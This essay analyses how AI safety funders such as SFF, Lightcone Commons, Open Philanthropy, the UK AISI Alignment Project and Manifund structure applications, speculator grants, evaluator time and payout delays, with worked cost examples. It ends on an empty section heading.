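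If the round later funds the same project, it repays the speculator. Oliver Habryka, who heads Lightcone Infrastructure, explains the accounting in the platform's launch post, *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026). Say a speculator had already given $10,000 to the benchmark in the example above. If the round then allocates $40,000 to the benchmark, $10,000 goes back into the speculator's budget and the benchmark gets the other $30,000. The benchmark still receives $40,000 in total, but $10,000 of it arrives months earlier. If the round allocates nothing, the benchmark keeps the $10,000 and the speculator has $10,000 less to give to others.

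How much a speculator can give away therefore depends on what share of their grants the round repays and how often rounds are held. Someone who starts with $100,000 and gets 80% back each time can eventually give $500,000, compared with $200,000 at 50%. With four rounds a year and 80% repaid, $100,000 supports about $295,000 of grants in the first year, whereas with one round a year it supports only the original $100,000 until the round ends. If a grant misses the cutoff for one round, SFF settles it in the next, so its speculators may wait a long time to get their money back.

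A speculator risks little of their budget by supporting an obvious winner, but the main benefit to the applicant is getting likely funding sooner. Supporting a project that the round might reject is riskier, but a quick grant can then determine whether the project happens at all. This risk gives speculators a reason to predict the evaluators' taste instead of following their own judgement, since they lose part of their budget if they support an unknown applicant they think is excellent and the evaluators overlook that applicant.

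Habryka encourages funders to correct for this by giving bigger budgets to people whose grants turn out well, and by partly repaying grants that the round only narrowly rejected. Lightspeed Grants similarly planned to adjust budgets according to how much value a quick grant seemed to have produced, and both approaches require someone to review the grants later.

In 2025 speculators paid out $0.59 million in excess of what the round recommended, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. That is less than 2% of the $35 million that Manifund counts in SFF's AI safety grants for the year. Speculators therefore lose little money on projects the round doesn't recommend, but this may be because they make small grants. A $5,000 grant to a project the round rejects adds only $5,000 to the excess, however poor the speculator's judgement was.

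A quick grant can matter to an applicant even when it is small. Suppose the independent researcher from the earlier example applied to SFF's main round on 22 April 2026 with two months of savings, and the money from the round arrived six months later. He would spend four months without income, at a cost of $16,000. A speculation grant of $10,000 in early June would cover two and a half of those months and reduce the cost to $6,000. He would also learn from it that his application had made it into the round.

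Young (2026), in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, worries that the field is returning to the freewheeling regranting of 2022, when the Future Fund gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and asks what Lightcone Commons could do to make it go better this time. Repayment limits how many bad grants one person can keep making, but it comes after the project has the money, so it can't prevent a harmful grant. Lightcone Commons lets each funder decide how much checking a direct grant needs, from a manual review to none, and more checking means a longer wait.

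### What it cost to run Lightspeed Grants

Lightspeed Grants opened in June 2023 and accepted requests for $5,000 to $5 million. The form was meant to take one to two hours. Habryka had noticed that nervous applicants often spend far more time on a form than it needs, or keep putting it off, so the team held weekly sessions where people could fill it in together and ask questions.

Applicants to Lightspeed Grants could expect a decision within 60 days, or within 14 if they asked for a quick grant and explained why it was urgent. Lightspeed asked people who weren't in a hurry not to use up the quick grantmakers' time. But asking for a quick grant did not lower an applicant's chances in the round, so someone without an urgent need, such as a salaried professor, might have asked for one anyway.

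About 600 requests came in, totaling roughly $150 million. If each took one to two hours, applicants spent 600 to 1,200 hours in total, whereas US scientists, on the earlier estimate, spend 855 hours for each federal grant awarded. Habryka judged that $15–20 million of the requests met the past bar of SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund, and guessed that another $5–10 million would have been found with more time. The round opened with a budget of $5 million and distributed around $10 million, so some good projects went unfunded.

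Habryka said everyone heard within two weeks whether they would get a quick grant. Decisions from the round came on time or perhaps a week or two late, and extra money then let the funders reverse some rejections. One commenter remembered the decisions taking much longer than expected, but still praised the round for giving applicants a clear date and keeping them informed. The commenter also thought the S-process was a strange choice for something meant to be fast, since it can't run until every input is ready and a small problem can delay everyone. Habryka replied that the programme's speed came from the quick grants.

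The round's five evaluators received $20,000 each, and the round took about eight months of Lightcone's staff time, much of it Habryka's. The evaluators' pay alone comes to 1% of the money distributed, or about $170 per application. Lightcone did not run a second round. Habryka estimated that Lightcone would need around $500,000 a year to keep running such rounds. Open Philanthropy had told Lightcone that it would fund only the LessWrong work, and later stopped funding that too. FTX was also suing Lightcone.

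Donors who pay for grants can point to the projects they funded, but there is no obvious sponsor for the work of reading 600 applications. Lightcone Commons pays for this work by charging funders an extra 5% on top of their grants, with 2% for the evaluators and 3% for the platform. Large donors get discounts. On $10 million in grants, a 5% fee would raise $500,000, the amount Habryka had said Lightcone needed for a year.

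### Nine minutes per application at SFF

SFF's main 2026 round closed on 22 April. SFF planned to announce its recommendations in September and pay the grants before the end of the year. It also planned smaller rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, with deadlines in June and July, announcements by the end of November and payment by the end of March 2027. It expected to give $20–40 million across all of them. It is unclear whether the main round met its September date.

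Speculators had until 6 May to approve grants for the main round, and their choices largely determined who took part. More than 95% of the applications evaluated in past SFF rounds had a speculation grant. An evaluator can add an application without one, but SFF says this is rare. An applicant therefore usually had to convince one speculator, working alone, before reaching the twelve people who were to judge the round. Speculators can also support late applications, which wait for the next round.

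More than 200 applications made it through this filter, according to Mowshowitz. SFF expected each evaluator to spend 30 hours on the round, or at most nine minutes per application. The time for reading was even shorter, because the 30 hours also covered other parts of the process. Mowshowitz has regularly spent more than the expected time, sometimes several times as much, and already knew many of the applicants, but still felt short of time. It was impossible to keep so many applications in mind at once, even with extensive notes.

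If all twelve evaluators put in 30 hours, they spent a combined average of 1.8 hours on each application, a little more than the Long-Term Future Fund's managers could give in their busiest year and far more than the four to eight minutes at Fast Grants. But SFF requires every evaluator to at least skim every application that has a speculation grant, so some of that time goes to twelve people learning the same basic facts. Mowshowitz complains that the procedures made evaluators return to all the applications several times without much benefit and broke the work into many small pieces.

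SFF's division into tracks doesn't reduce this work much, because evaluators in any track can consider every application in the main round. In 2025 evaluators crossed between tracks so often that SFF called the distinctions between the tracks less meaningful.

At this rate, each additional application takes nearly two hours of the evaluators' combined time, but the speculator who approves it doesn't bear that burden. Speculators therefore have little reason to keep out a borderline project when they can let it in with a small grant, and more quick grants can make the round worse for everyone in it. Repaying speculators less for applications that evaluators considered a waste of time would give them a reason to be stricter, but would also make them more cautious about unknown applicants.

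Mowshowitz says that SFF's new AI tools helped a lot in 2026 and that better software could easily have saved more time. Mowshowitz agrees with specific criticisms of the process in a post by someone called Zack, but is still positive about it overall. The best opportunities had improved so much that Mowshowitz would happily have recommended far more money than the round had available.

Thirty hours is less than a full working week, but an SFF round takes six to eight months. Reading applications faster, for example by adding evaluators, would therefore do little to shorten the applicant's wait unless SFF also spent less time on meetings, funders' decisions and payments.

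### One application for several funders

Lightcone Commons' application has four required sections, covering what applicants are working on, what they would do with funding, who is involved and logistical details. Applicants can write as much or as little as they like. Lightcone Commons' *Apply* says the application takes a few minutes. Filling in the form may take that long, but planning a request for several hundred thousand dollars probably takes longer.

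Applicants can keep editing after they submit, which makes it easier to apply early with a rough version and saves them from starting again if their plans change. But it also means that submitting no longer marks the end of the work, so an anxious applicant might keep polishing for two months. The contest model would predict this if evaluators reward the extra polish.

The platform saves more time by letting many funders read the same application. It imported recent applications from the Long-Term Future Fund, which closed that August, and from Manifund and another site called grantmaking.ai, and emailed the applicants so they could update them. Evaluators can also recommend organisations that never applied. In the decision rule, the applicant incurs *C* once, and each additional funder raises *p*. If the independent researcher would otherwise have spent five hours applying to each of five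 funders, he saves 20 hours, worth $600 at his rate, and no longer has to guess which of them would like his project.

Funders with a narrower interest can use the same form. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*, people who apply through that fund, which the organisation Ought sponsors, also enter the general round. A funder can therefore attract a particular kind of project without making applicants write another application.

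Sharing has a drawback for applicants, because funders, evaluators and direct grantors can all see an application by default and may show it to outsiders for advice. Someone who sends a poor application to one funder can send a better one elsewhere, but on a shared platform everybody may have seen the first attempt. Applicants with sensitive information can leave it out and ask evaluators to contact them for it.

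Lightcone Commons is also easier than SFF for people without an organisation. It arranges fiscal sponsorship for individuals whose work counts as charitable, so they don't have to find a sponsor before applying. But it warns applicants in India and Russia that it probably can't pay them. One Indian commenter suggested paying for research under a service contract, which Indian law treats differently from a foreign donation. Habryka promised to look into it, but the warning was still there in mid-November.

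### Evaluators who can skip applications

Evaluators on Lightcone Commons don't have to read everything. Mowshowitz, who joined the first round, planned to leave out most projects outside their main areas of interest. If SFF's twelve evaluators had each taken a quarter of its 200 applications, each application would have had three readers spending 36 minutes each, instead of twelve readers spending nine minutes each.

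That assumes the evaluators divide the applications evenly, but nobody at Lightcone Commons ensures this. Five of the seven evaluators confirmed at launch were Mowshowitz, Habryka, Yafah Edelman of the research group Epoch AI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI. Several evaluators were likely to read a proposal on AI risk, but there might have been none who would read one on preventing pandemics, which the call also allowed. SFF's rule wastes time, but it guarantees that someone who could support an application at least glances at it.

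Lightcone's staff read each application when it arrives, rate it from one to five stars and tag it by subject. Evaluators also see a score from Pangram, a tool that estimates how much of a text AI wrote. They get a generous budget for language models and can use them however they choose, since no scoring scheme is required. People make the funding decisions, unlike in the British cybersecurity call that used AI to reject half its applications. But an evaluator with thousands of words to read and the freedom to skip them will probably start with the applications that have the most stars. One commenter asked whether the staff's criteria would end up steering the money. That seems likely to some extent, since a one-star application can be funded only if someone still chooses to read it.

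The platform expects new evaluators to put in at least 40 to 50 hours when they start, and 20 to 30 hours in each round. In return they share the 2% fee. On $20 million this comes to $400,000, or about $57,000 each if split equally among the seven evaluators. But evaluators earn more if funders route more money through them, which gives them a reason to explain their choices well and cover more applications, but also to recommend projects that rich donors already like.

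Paying evaluators doesn't necessarily add new ones. Mowshowitz worked on both SFF's 2026 round and the first round of Lightcone Commons, and Caleb Parikh, another of the seven, also ran the Long-Term Future Fund. In the summer, Mowshowitz planned to publish a new edition of an annual guide to nonprofits soon, but had not found time by December and offered a shorter update instead in *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That autumn's AI news may have contributed to the delay as much as the grant applications did. Still, if several funders rely on the same few people, adding another fast round may slow down the other rounds.

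### The first round's dates

Applications for the first round closed on 23 August. Recommendations were due by roughly 23 October, and most winners were to receive their money within another month. Tallinn's $10 million depended on other funders giving as much. At launch, others were tentatively listed as giving about $14 million, including $5 million from Dustin Moskovitz.

The public results came after the target date of "roughly" 23 October. Manifund could find none on 1 November, but by 14 November the Lightcone Commons website said that the grants had been decided and offered a report on the round. The results therefore appeared between nine days and about three weeks after the target date, though at least one applicant, Manifold Markets, heard sooner. Even a short delay matters by Hepburn's standard, but Hepburn wanted a fixed date and this one was only approximate.

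Rounds can easily overrun because whenever one funder changes a budget or a priority, all the others may change theirs in response, and the round ends only when everyone has approved the final list. Habryka can remove a funder if this goes on too long. After approving the list, funders have two months to pay, and those who don't are banned from future rounds.

The platform planned a round every three months. Under the dates announced at launch, someone who applied on 24 August would have waited until about 23 January. A commenter complained that waits of two to five months were longer than at other major funders. Habryka answered that applications would close early only in the first round, and that later applicants would wait about two months on average. Direct grants should be much faster. They were limited in the first round, but Lightcone hopes that most successful applicants will eventually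 get at least part of their money within one or two weeks.

Habryka also hopes to move to monthly rounds in early 2027 and cut the average wait to two or three weeks. Applicants would wait about 15 days on average for a monthly round to close, which leaves at most six days for the decision. Evaluators could manage this only if they read applications as they arrived. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers found that kind of steady part-time work hard, although Lightcone's evaluators would be better paid and could skip anything they had no time for.

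## Two targeted calls of 2025, from Open Philanthropy and the UK government

The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons consider almost any project within a broad mission. In 2025, Open Philanthropy and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models and studies their risks, named specific technical problems they wanted researchers to work on. Both asked for a short expression of interest (EOI) before a full proposal and hoped to attract people who had never worked on AI safety. But they set very different rules on who could apply, when, and how they would pay out the money.

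### Open Philanthropy's 21 research areas

Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million over five months and had much more available if the applications were good enough. Grants would typically be between $50,000 and $5 million and could pay for anything from access to AI models to a new research organisation. The 21 areas fell into five groups.

| Group | Areas | Favoured | High bar | Example of a project |
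|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking and defending models | 5 | 4 | 0 | Test whether safety training removes a flaw that researchers planted in a model |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour | 5 | 2 | 0 | Find out when a model pretends to accept its training |
| Looking inside models | 7 | 1 | 1 | Catch harmful actions from a model's internal activity |
| Trust based on theory | 2 | 1 | 0 | Estimate the chance of misbehaviour too rare to find by testing |
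| Other approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 | Propose a new way to align systems far more capable than people |

Half of the favoured areas were in the first group, where one team tries to make a model follow a rule with very high reliability while another looks for cases where it fails. The three areas with a high bar were new types of model that would be easier to understand, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and entirely new plans for aligning superintelligent systems.

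Proposals in those three areas are probably also among the hardest to judge. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its list leaned towards subjects its evaluators already knew and wasn't meant to rank areas by importance. Evaluators can assess familiar projects quickly, but a researcher with an unfamiliar idea may do worse partly because nobody on the staff has the background to assess it.

The EOI was only 300 words long, but writing a good one took preparation. Under the announcement, *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP* (2025), a newcomer asked how proposals usually fail. The reply listed four common faults: not reading the eligibility criteria, not explaining how the project differs from earlier work, not understanding that work, and showing no experience with machine-learning projects. Newcomers could fix most of these by reading the papers Open Philanthropy listed for each area,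 and those without experience could work with a mentor. Experts had already done the reading, so the word limit saved them more time than it saved newcomers.

Staff read EOIs as they arrived and expected to answer within two weeks. The form closed on 15 April 2025, but for another three months, applicants whose first EOI had received a "revise and resubmit" could send a new version, and others could apply late if they accepted a slower reply and a high bar.

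Open Philanthropy also dropped its 15 July deadline for full proposals so that they would arrive at a steadier pace. It still recommended submitting within six weeks of an invitation and warned that its bar would rise during August and September as staff moved to other work. A rising bar gives applicants a reason to submit early without causing a rush at a single deadline.

An applicant who sent an EOI on the last day and followed this timetable would have had a reply by 29 April, submitted a full proposal by 10 June and received a decision around 10 August. If the legal work then took 50 days, the median for a US university, the money would have arrived at the end of September. The little evidence on actual decisions fits these dates. A university notice of 2 September, reproduced in Granted AI's *AI safety research attracts funding from Open Philanthropy* (2025), announced that the computer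 scientist Huan Sun had won two grants from the call.

Open Philanthropy described the call as partly an experiment to measure demand for AI safety funding, so it encouraged people to apply even if they weren't sure they would accept a grant. For example, someone looking for a faculty job could ask for money to start a laboratory while still considering a job in industry. Each person could submit any number of expressions of interest.

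This probably brought in ideas that a stricter call would have missed, but it also made the number of EOIs a poor measure of demand. Some EOIs would have come from people who later turned the money down, and others from people who applied more than once. A better measure would be the number of full proposals that staff would have funded with an unlimited budget. Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published either number.

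### The Alignment Project

AISI launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with £15 million from a coalition that included its Canadian counterpart, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. The call was for research on how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they try to, and how to design systems that don't try. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, grants would typically be between £50,000 and £1 million.

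The EOI allowed up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on deliverables and timing, and 200 on the budget. Applicants also listed their five most relevant research outputs. The 1,200-word total is four times Open Philanthropy's limit and the same as the Australian health services scheme's limit for an entire proposal.

The deadline was 10 September, six weeks after the launch, and AISI accepted nothing late. It planned to announce a shortlist one week later. Shortlisted applicants then had until 15 October to write a full application with help from a research sponsor, an AISI researcher who advised them on their methods, risks and budget. Sponsors had also assessed the EOIs, but a separate panel judged the full applications so that sponsors wouldn't be arguing for applications they had helped to write. AISI planned to announce decisions between 5 and 19 November.

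UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 of them (about 13%) and funded 60 (about 7.5%). The other 41 shortlisted teams spent up to four weeks on a full application and received no grant. The success rate for full applications was 59%, compared with 91% at the Esmée Fairbairn Foundation.

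The government announced the first grants on 20 February 2026, in a statement quoted by Granted AI, a directory of funding opportunities. That was more than five months after the deadline and three months after the last planned decision date, though applicants may have heard privately earlier.

Fundraising may explain part of the delay. By early December, Geoffrey Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, was publicly appealing for donors. Irving's team had found about 100 very promising applications and needed another £13–17 million to fund them. By February the coalition had raised another £12 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The £27 million total paid for 60 grants averaging £450,000 each. The original £15 million would have paid for about 33 grants of that size.

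In effect, AISI tested demand in the way Open Philanthropy had described. It could show donors how many good projects it had found and how much more money they would need. The longer wait was probably worthwhile for the applicants who won grants because of the extra money.

### Who could lead a project, and how AISI paid

UK AISI required lead applicants to have an employment contract with an eligible organisation for the whole grant. *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that most PhD students therefore could not lead a project, but could join one. Independent researchers could apply, and AISI would usually pair them with an organisation to receive and manage the money. Career changers were less likely to be approved unless they could show relevant expertise and a record of finishing similar work.

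AISI paid monthly in arrears, after grantees reported on their milestones, and paid in advance only in exceptional cases. Grantees therefore had to cover salaries in the meantime. A university can usually do this, but a small nonprofit might struggle, and the independent researcher in the earlier example would already be losing $4,000 a month.

The timetable also suited work that an existing team could start at once. Projects were to start about two weeks after the parties signed the agreement, and AISI recommended that those it funded directly last only four to six months. Someone at the information webinar pointed out that this left no time to recruit researchers. AISI replied that applicants could build recruitment into their plans and that it wouldn't reject a strong proposal for this reason alone.

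AISI gave unsuccessful applicants no individual feedback but said they could revise their proposals for future rounds. In February it expected the next round to open that summer, and UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* gave the same date. By August, however, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* carried a notice that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, which left more than 700 unsuccessful first-round applications without a second round to enter. AISI did expect to run other academic grant programmes.

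AISI did not give a reason. One factor may be that some of the people who had run the project were leaving, since a grant programme that depends on expert sponsors is hard to repeat without them. *Resolution fka Sequent* introduces a new alignment research organisation whose founders include Irving and other members of AISI's alignment team.

### Which differences come from the mechanics

The table compares the two calls. A dash means that Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published the figure.

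| | Open Philanthropy's technical call | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | About $40M, possibly more | £15M, later £27M |
| Typical grant | $50,000–$5M | £50,000–£1M |
| First form | 300 words | Up to 1,200 words and a research record |
| Window for EOIs | Until 15 April 2025, with late entries at a high bar | 30 July to 10 September 2025 |
| Planned reply to EOI | Within 2 weeks of submission | 1 week after the deadline |
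| Time to write in full | 6 weeks recommended | 4 weeks, with a sponsor |
| Planned decision | About 2 months after the full proposal | 3–5 weeks after the full application |
| Who could lead | No employment rule, and graduate students could apply | Employees of eligible organisations, with hosts for some independents |
| Overheads | Up to 10% of direct costs | Eligible overheads covered |
| Applications | – | More than 800 |
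| Invited to write in full | – | 101 |
| Grants | – | 60 |

Only AISI has published figures, so nobody outside Open Philanthropy can compare the two groups of applicants directly. But the rules of each call give some idea of who would have applied.

The length of the first form probably mattered less than it seems. Suppose the professor from the earlier example needs eight hours for AISI's EOI and 40 for a full application. She has a 13% chance of reaching the second stage, so she expects to spend about 13 hours, worth $1,300. A three-month wait costs her another $600. At a funding rate of 7.5%, her expected gain is $3,000, so she would apply, just as she would if the first form took only an hour.

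A shorter form makes a difference if she doubts her chances. If she thinks she has a 5% chance of an invitation and a 3% chance of a grant, her expected gain is $1,200. The longer form would cost her $1,600 including the wait, and the shorter one $900, so she would fill in only the shorter one. Open Philanthropy's form therefore suited its request that people apply even if they weren't sure they should.

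AISI's fixed window would also have excluded anyone who spent August on holiday or heard about the call in mid-September, whereas Open Philanthropy still accepted late applications but held them to a higher standard.

Other likely differences have little to do with the application process. AISI's employment rule would have produced a more academic applicant pool even with a 300-word form and no deadline. Open Philanthropy's higher maximum grant would have appealed more to founders of new organisations. Its 10% limit on overheads might have put off universities that normally charge more, although Open Philanthropy offered to make some grants as gifts if a university waived overheads on donations.

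The funder's name may have mattered too, since a mathematician or economist may find it easier to explain a government grant to colleagues than one from a private foundation known for its concern about AI. AISI's winners did come from fields as varied as mathematics and economics, but AISI had also asked for ideas from people who had never considered the subject, so its topics and publicity could explain the variety just as well. The winners came from only eight countries, compared with 42 among the applicants.

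Comparing two calls from the same funder would make it easier to isolate the effect of the application mechanics. In March 2025 UK AISI had opened another call, the Challenge Fund, which had the same two stages and offered up to £200,000 per project, but promised to answer each EOI two to four weeks after submission instead of on a fixed day. If AISI published figures on the applicants to both calls, any differences could not be due to the funder's name, though they could still be due to grant size or topic.

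### How much time two stages save

A two-stage form saves applicants time because most of them never write the long part. If an EOI takes *e* hours, a full proposal takes *F* hours and the funder invites a share *q* of applicants, the average applicant spends

*e* + *q* × *F*

hours instead of *F*. When the funder invites 20%, this saves time as long as the EOI takes less than 80% as long as the full proposal.

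In its call for AI governance proposals, Open Philanthropy suggested spending no more than an hour on the expression of interest (EOI) and expected a full proposal to take two to six hours, in both cases for someone who already had a plan. If 500 applicants all wrote full proposals, averaging four hours each, they would spend 2,000 hours in total. If they each spent an hour on an EOI and only 100 went on to write full proposals, the total would be 900 hours.

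The table repeats the calculation for a conventional academic proposal of 171 hours.

| 500 applicants, 100 invited | One stage | Two stages | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-hour EOI, 4-hour proposal | 2,000 hours | 900 hours | 55% |
| 1-hour EOI, 171-hour proposal | 85,500 hours | 17,600 hours | 79% |
| 171-hour proposal, with 120 of the hours spent before the EOI | 85,500 hours | 65,100 hours | 24% |

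In the last row, applicants do most of the work before submitting the first form, as British health researchers had complained. A two-stage process still saves some time in this case, but far less than one would expect from the length of the form. AISI reduced this problem by accepting a rough budget in the EOI and letting people submit the EOI before their university had approved the project.

If AISI's applicants needed eight hours for the EOI and 40 for the full application, they spent about 10,400 hours in total, or 174 per grant, roughly a fifth of the 855 hours estimated earlier for US federal grants. About 60% of the time would have gone into EOIs, because there were eight times as many EOIs as full applications. Halving the length of the EOI form would therefore have saved more time than halving the full application.

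A short first form may also attract more people. In the governance example, if staff still invited only 100 applicants to submit full proposals, 1,600 people could fill in a one-hour EOI before applicants' total time reached the 2,000 hours of a single-stage call. If staff needed ten minutes for each EOI and two hours for each full proposal, they would spend about 470 hours reading, compared with 1,000 hours for 500 full proposals. But they would reject 94% of applicants based on a few hundred words.

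Some of those rejections would be mistakes, and the funder would never see the full proposals that could reveal them. It could check by inviting ten of the rejected applicants, chosen at random, to write full proposals. At four hours each, the applicants would spend 40 hours in total. If the reviewers liked several of those ten proposals, the first stage would be rejecting too many good ones.

Short first forms now seem to be common in targeted calls. In autumn 2026 the Astralis Foundation offered around $10 million for work on how countries other than the US and China can help make AI safe. According to its *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), the initial application should take under an hour, and applicants should get a reply within four weeks and a final decision within eight. Like Open Philanthropy, the foundation read applications as they came in but set a deadline. Its deadline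 was 23 October, so the last applicants should have a decision by 18 December.

### The staff time behind a call

AISI's plan to assess all its EOIs in one week shows how many people it can take to meet a fixed deadline. At 15 minutes each, 800 EOIs take 200 hours, or a full week's work for five people. The sponsors then had 101 teams to advise over the following month.

Writing a targeted call also takes work. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, which describes a placement for trainees, writing one section of a request for proposals usually involves a long review of the research and conversations with many outside experts. The technical call described 21 areas, each with its own criteria, key papers and example projects.

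Most of the staff time probably goes into investigating the most promising proposals. For example, if staff spent ten minutes on each of 500 EOIs, two hours on each of 100 full proposals, and 20 hours investigating each of the 40 most promising projects, the total would be about 1,080 hours, including 800 on investigations. Shortening the forms further would hardly reduce the time spent on investigations.

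The AI governance call used short forms throughout, but the workload was still too much for its staff. It covered six subjects, including law, international agreements and the policies of AI companies. Applicants were to hear back within three weeks, and most within one. Staff aimed to decide on full proposals within another three weeks, but a positive decision at that stage only started an investigation. To save time, they gave most rejected applicants no feedback and suggested that people seeking less than $200,000 a year try other funders first.

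Open Philanthropy had hoped to keep the form open indefinitely but warned that it might have to pause if it lacked staff. The call closed on 25 January 2026, by which time the organisation had become Coefficient Giving. In the closing notice, it said it would put more staff time into finding and filling critical gaps itself, and less into this call. It expected to open more governance calls but hadn't decided when.

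Luke Muehlhauser, who leads its grantmaking on AI governance and policy, explained the decision in a May 2026 appeal for job applicants. Many important gaps had not attracted good applications, so staff had shifted towards active grantmaking. Muehlhauser's examples of missing projects included a credible scorecard for AI companies and technology for verifying international agreements. Active grantmaking takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications, and Muehlhauser would have preferred to have enough staff to do both.

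If staff grant a third as much money per hour when they recruit founders, each dollar has to do more than three times as much good to justify the switch. That is possible when nobody is working on an important problem, but only if staff are right about which problems matter. Closing the call also removed a way for people staff had never met to tell them they were wrong about that.

### Why good organisations can still lack money

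Muehlhauser said a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and that making one fewer hire would usually leave millions unspent for another year. The blogger Scott Alexander, who has sometimes evaluated for SFF, found this hard to understand. He could immediately name five organisations that could make good use of an extra $10 million, including the AI evaluators METR and Apollo and the training programme MATS.

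Alexander pointed out that SFF hires people temporarily, has them look into applications for a month or two and moves millions of dollars to organisations like these. Alexander argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving should be able to do the same, and if it is too hard to do well without experienced staff, SFF may be doing harm and should stop. Alexander couldn't see how SFF could be useful while Coefficient Giving was short of grantmakers and these organisations were short of money.

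Muehlhauser didn't comment on the five organisations but gave several reasons why a good one might still need money. It might want to rely less on Coefficient Giving, in which case money from other funders is worth more to it. It might have useful ways to spend more money that fall below Coefficient Giving's bar. It might have made new plans soon after its last grant, when staff didn't have the capacity to investigate it again, or it might be in the queue for a renewal. Or it might have recently won a large grant that outsiders hadn't heard about.

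Muehlhauser said that many of SFF's recent grantees already had money from Coefficient Giving, and that private information made some look less promising. SFF also mainly responds to applications, whereas the new staff would spend most of their time on strategy and active grantmaking.

This answers part of the objection, since more staff would not help an organisation that wants other donors or one whose plans don't meet the bar. But Muehlhauser also conceded that some organisations were waiting only because nobody had time to look at them again. For a grantee that staff already know well, a short review like SFF's might be enough. One commenter suggested that Coefficient Giving tell SFF which of these reasons applied to each organisation, so that SFF could concentrate on those held up only by a lack of staff time.

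Coefficient Giving has since found ways to grant more money with its existing staff. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (autumn 2026) reports that the funder has shortened its investigations and removed steps for grants clearly above its bar. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and training, slightly more than in all of 2025.

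These changes suggest that Alexander was right that some of the money could move faster, though Coefficient Giving still calls staff time its main constraint. Much of the increase came from larger grants, which take less staff time per dollar but go mostly to people the staff already know or have sought out. Epoch AI received $68 million over three years, more than twice what it had received over the previous four. The largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, which Irving and colleagues left AISI to start. That was roughly four times the budget that the Alignment Project had divided among 60 projects.

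## AI safety grants decided in days or weeks

Coefficient Giving sped up its grants in 2026 by removing steps from its existing process. Some smaller AI safety programmes promised quick answers from the start, as Fast Grants had done for Covid-19 research. These programmes save time by letting one person decide, keeping grants small, sharing information publicly or paying for only one kind of cost.

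### OpenAI's fast grants of 2024

OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants, one of the first such programmes, has ended. OpenAI announced it on 14 December 2023, offering $10 million in grants for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. A commenter under *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* noted that at least half the money came from Eric Schmidt's philanthropy. According to OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, academic laboratories, nonprofits and individuals could request $100,000 to $2 million, and graduate students a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half of it a stipend and half for computing and research.

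OpenAI wanted to attract people who had never worked on the subject, so it kept the process simple. It advised applicants to write a short main application and attach anything longer. Winners had to send a brief email every quarter and publish their results. OpenAI also hoped to give students their computing money directly. This can save weeks, since Coefficient Giving, for example, pays individuals much faster than it pays universities.

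Applications closed on 18 February 2024, and OpenAI promised answers within four weeks, by 17 March. Someone who applied on the first day could therefore have waited 94 days, and might have heard sooner from a fund that accepted applications all year and took two months to decide.

OpenAI does not seem to have published the number of applications or awards. One known recipient is Neuronpedia, which makes tools for studying what happens inside AI models. OpenAI later dissolved the team behind the programme, according to a New Yorker investigation cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*. Applications for the new fellowship closed on 3 May 2026, and successful applicants were to hear by 25 July, 83 days later.

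### One decider instead of a panel

Manifund has run a regranting programme since 2023, modelled on the Future Fund's. An applicant posts a public proposal with the minimum funding the project needs and how much more it could use. A regrantor may find the proposal on the site or have already asked the applicant to post it. For example, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind invited the research group Forethought to apply and then gave it $200,000.

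Regrantors don't need each other's agreement, and they usually explain their grants in public. Manifund's staff also approve projects, but with the equivalent of about two full-time people, they can't investigate each one at length. Manifund says it can get money into a recipient's bank account less than a week after a regrantor recommends the grant.

That week doesn't include the time it takes a regrantor to notice the proposal, for which Manifund gives no figure. Regrantors have other jobs, and Manifund asks them for at least five hours a month. In the cycle that began in April 2025, they made 15 grants in May but 4 in September. A proposal posted in a quiet month might take much longer to be noticed by a regrantor than to be paid.

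Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* reports that 13 regrantors gave about $2 million of the roughly $6 million Manifund moved in 2025. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 146 grants for the 2025 cycle, which ran until June 2026. The median grant was about $6,500, but the ten largest made up 43% of the money. Two people, Ryan Kidd and Manifund's chief executive Austin Chen, made 68 of the grants, so someone who needed a few thousand dollars depended heavily on one of them taking an interest.

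Some donors and regrantors have set up their own small programmes on the platform. The researcher Leo Gao asked Manifund for help with the logistics of very small grants and launched a programme for them the same day. By the time *Find funding fast* came out, Gao had made ten grants of $10,000. The regrantor Marcus Abramovitch leads the Falcon Fund, which offers $25,000 to $150,000 and aims to decide in about a week. It made five grants worth $140,000 between April and late September 2026.

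The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) has no open application. JueYan Zhang, a former hedge fund manager, runs it more or less alone. Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund* says the fund has raised more than $30 million from several donors and committed to more than 150 grants. Its grants through Manifund in 2025 and 2026 averaged about $100,000, but it also makes small ones. An older list of its grants includes $13,000 for an American PhD student to take a temporary job in a British government department.

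AISTOF doesn't publish its decision times, though *Find funding fast* recommends it for its speed. People Zhang approaches may have to write almost nothing, but everyone else can only post a proposal on Manifund and hope Zhang sees it.

### A small grant nobody had applied for

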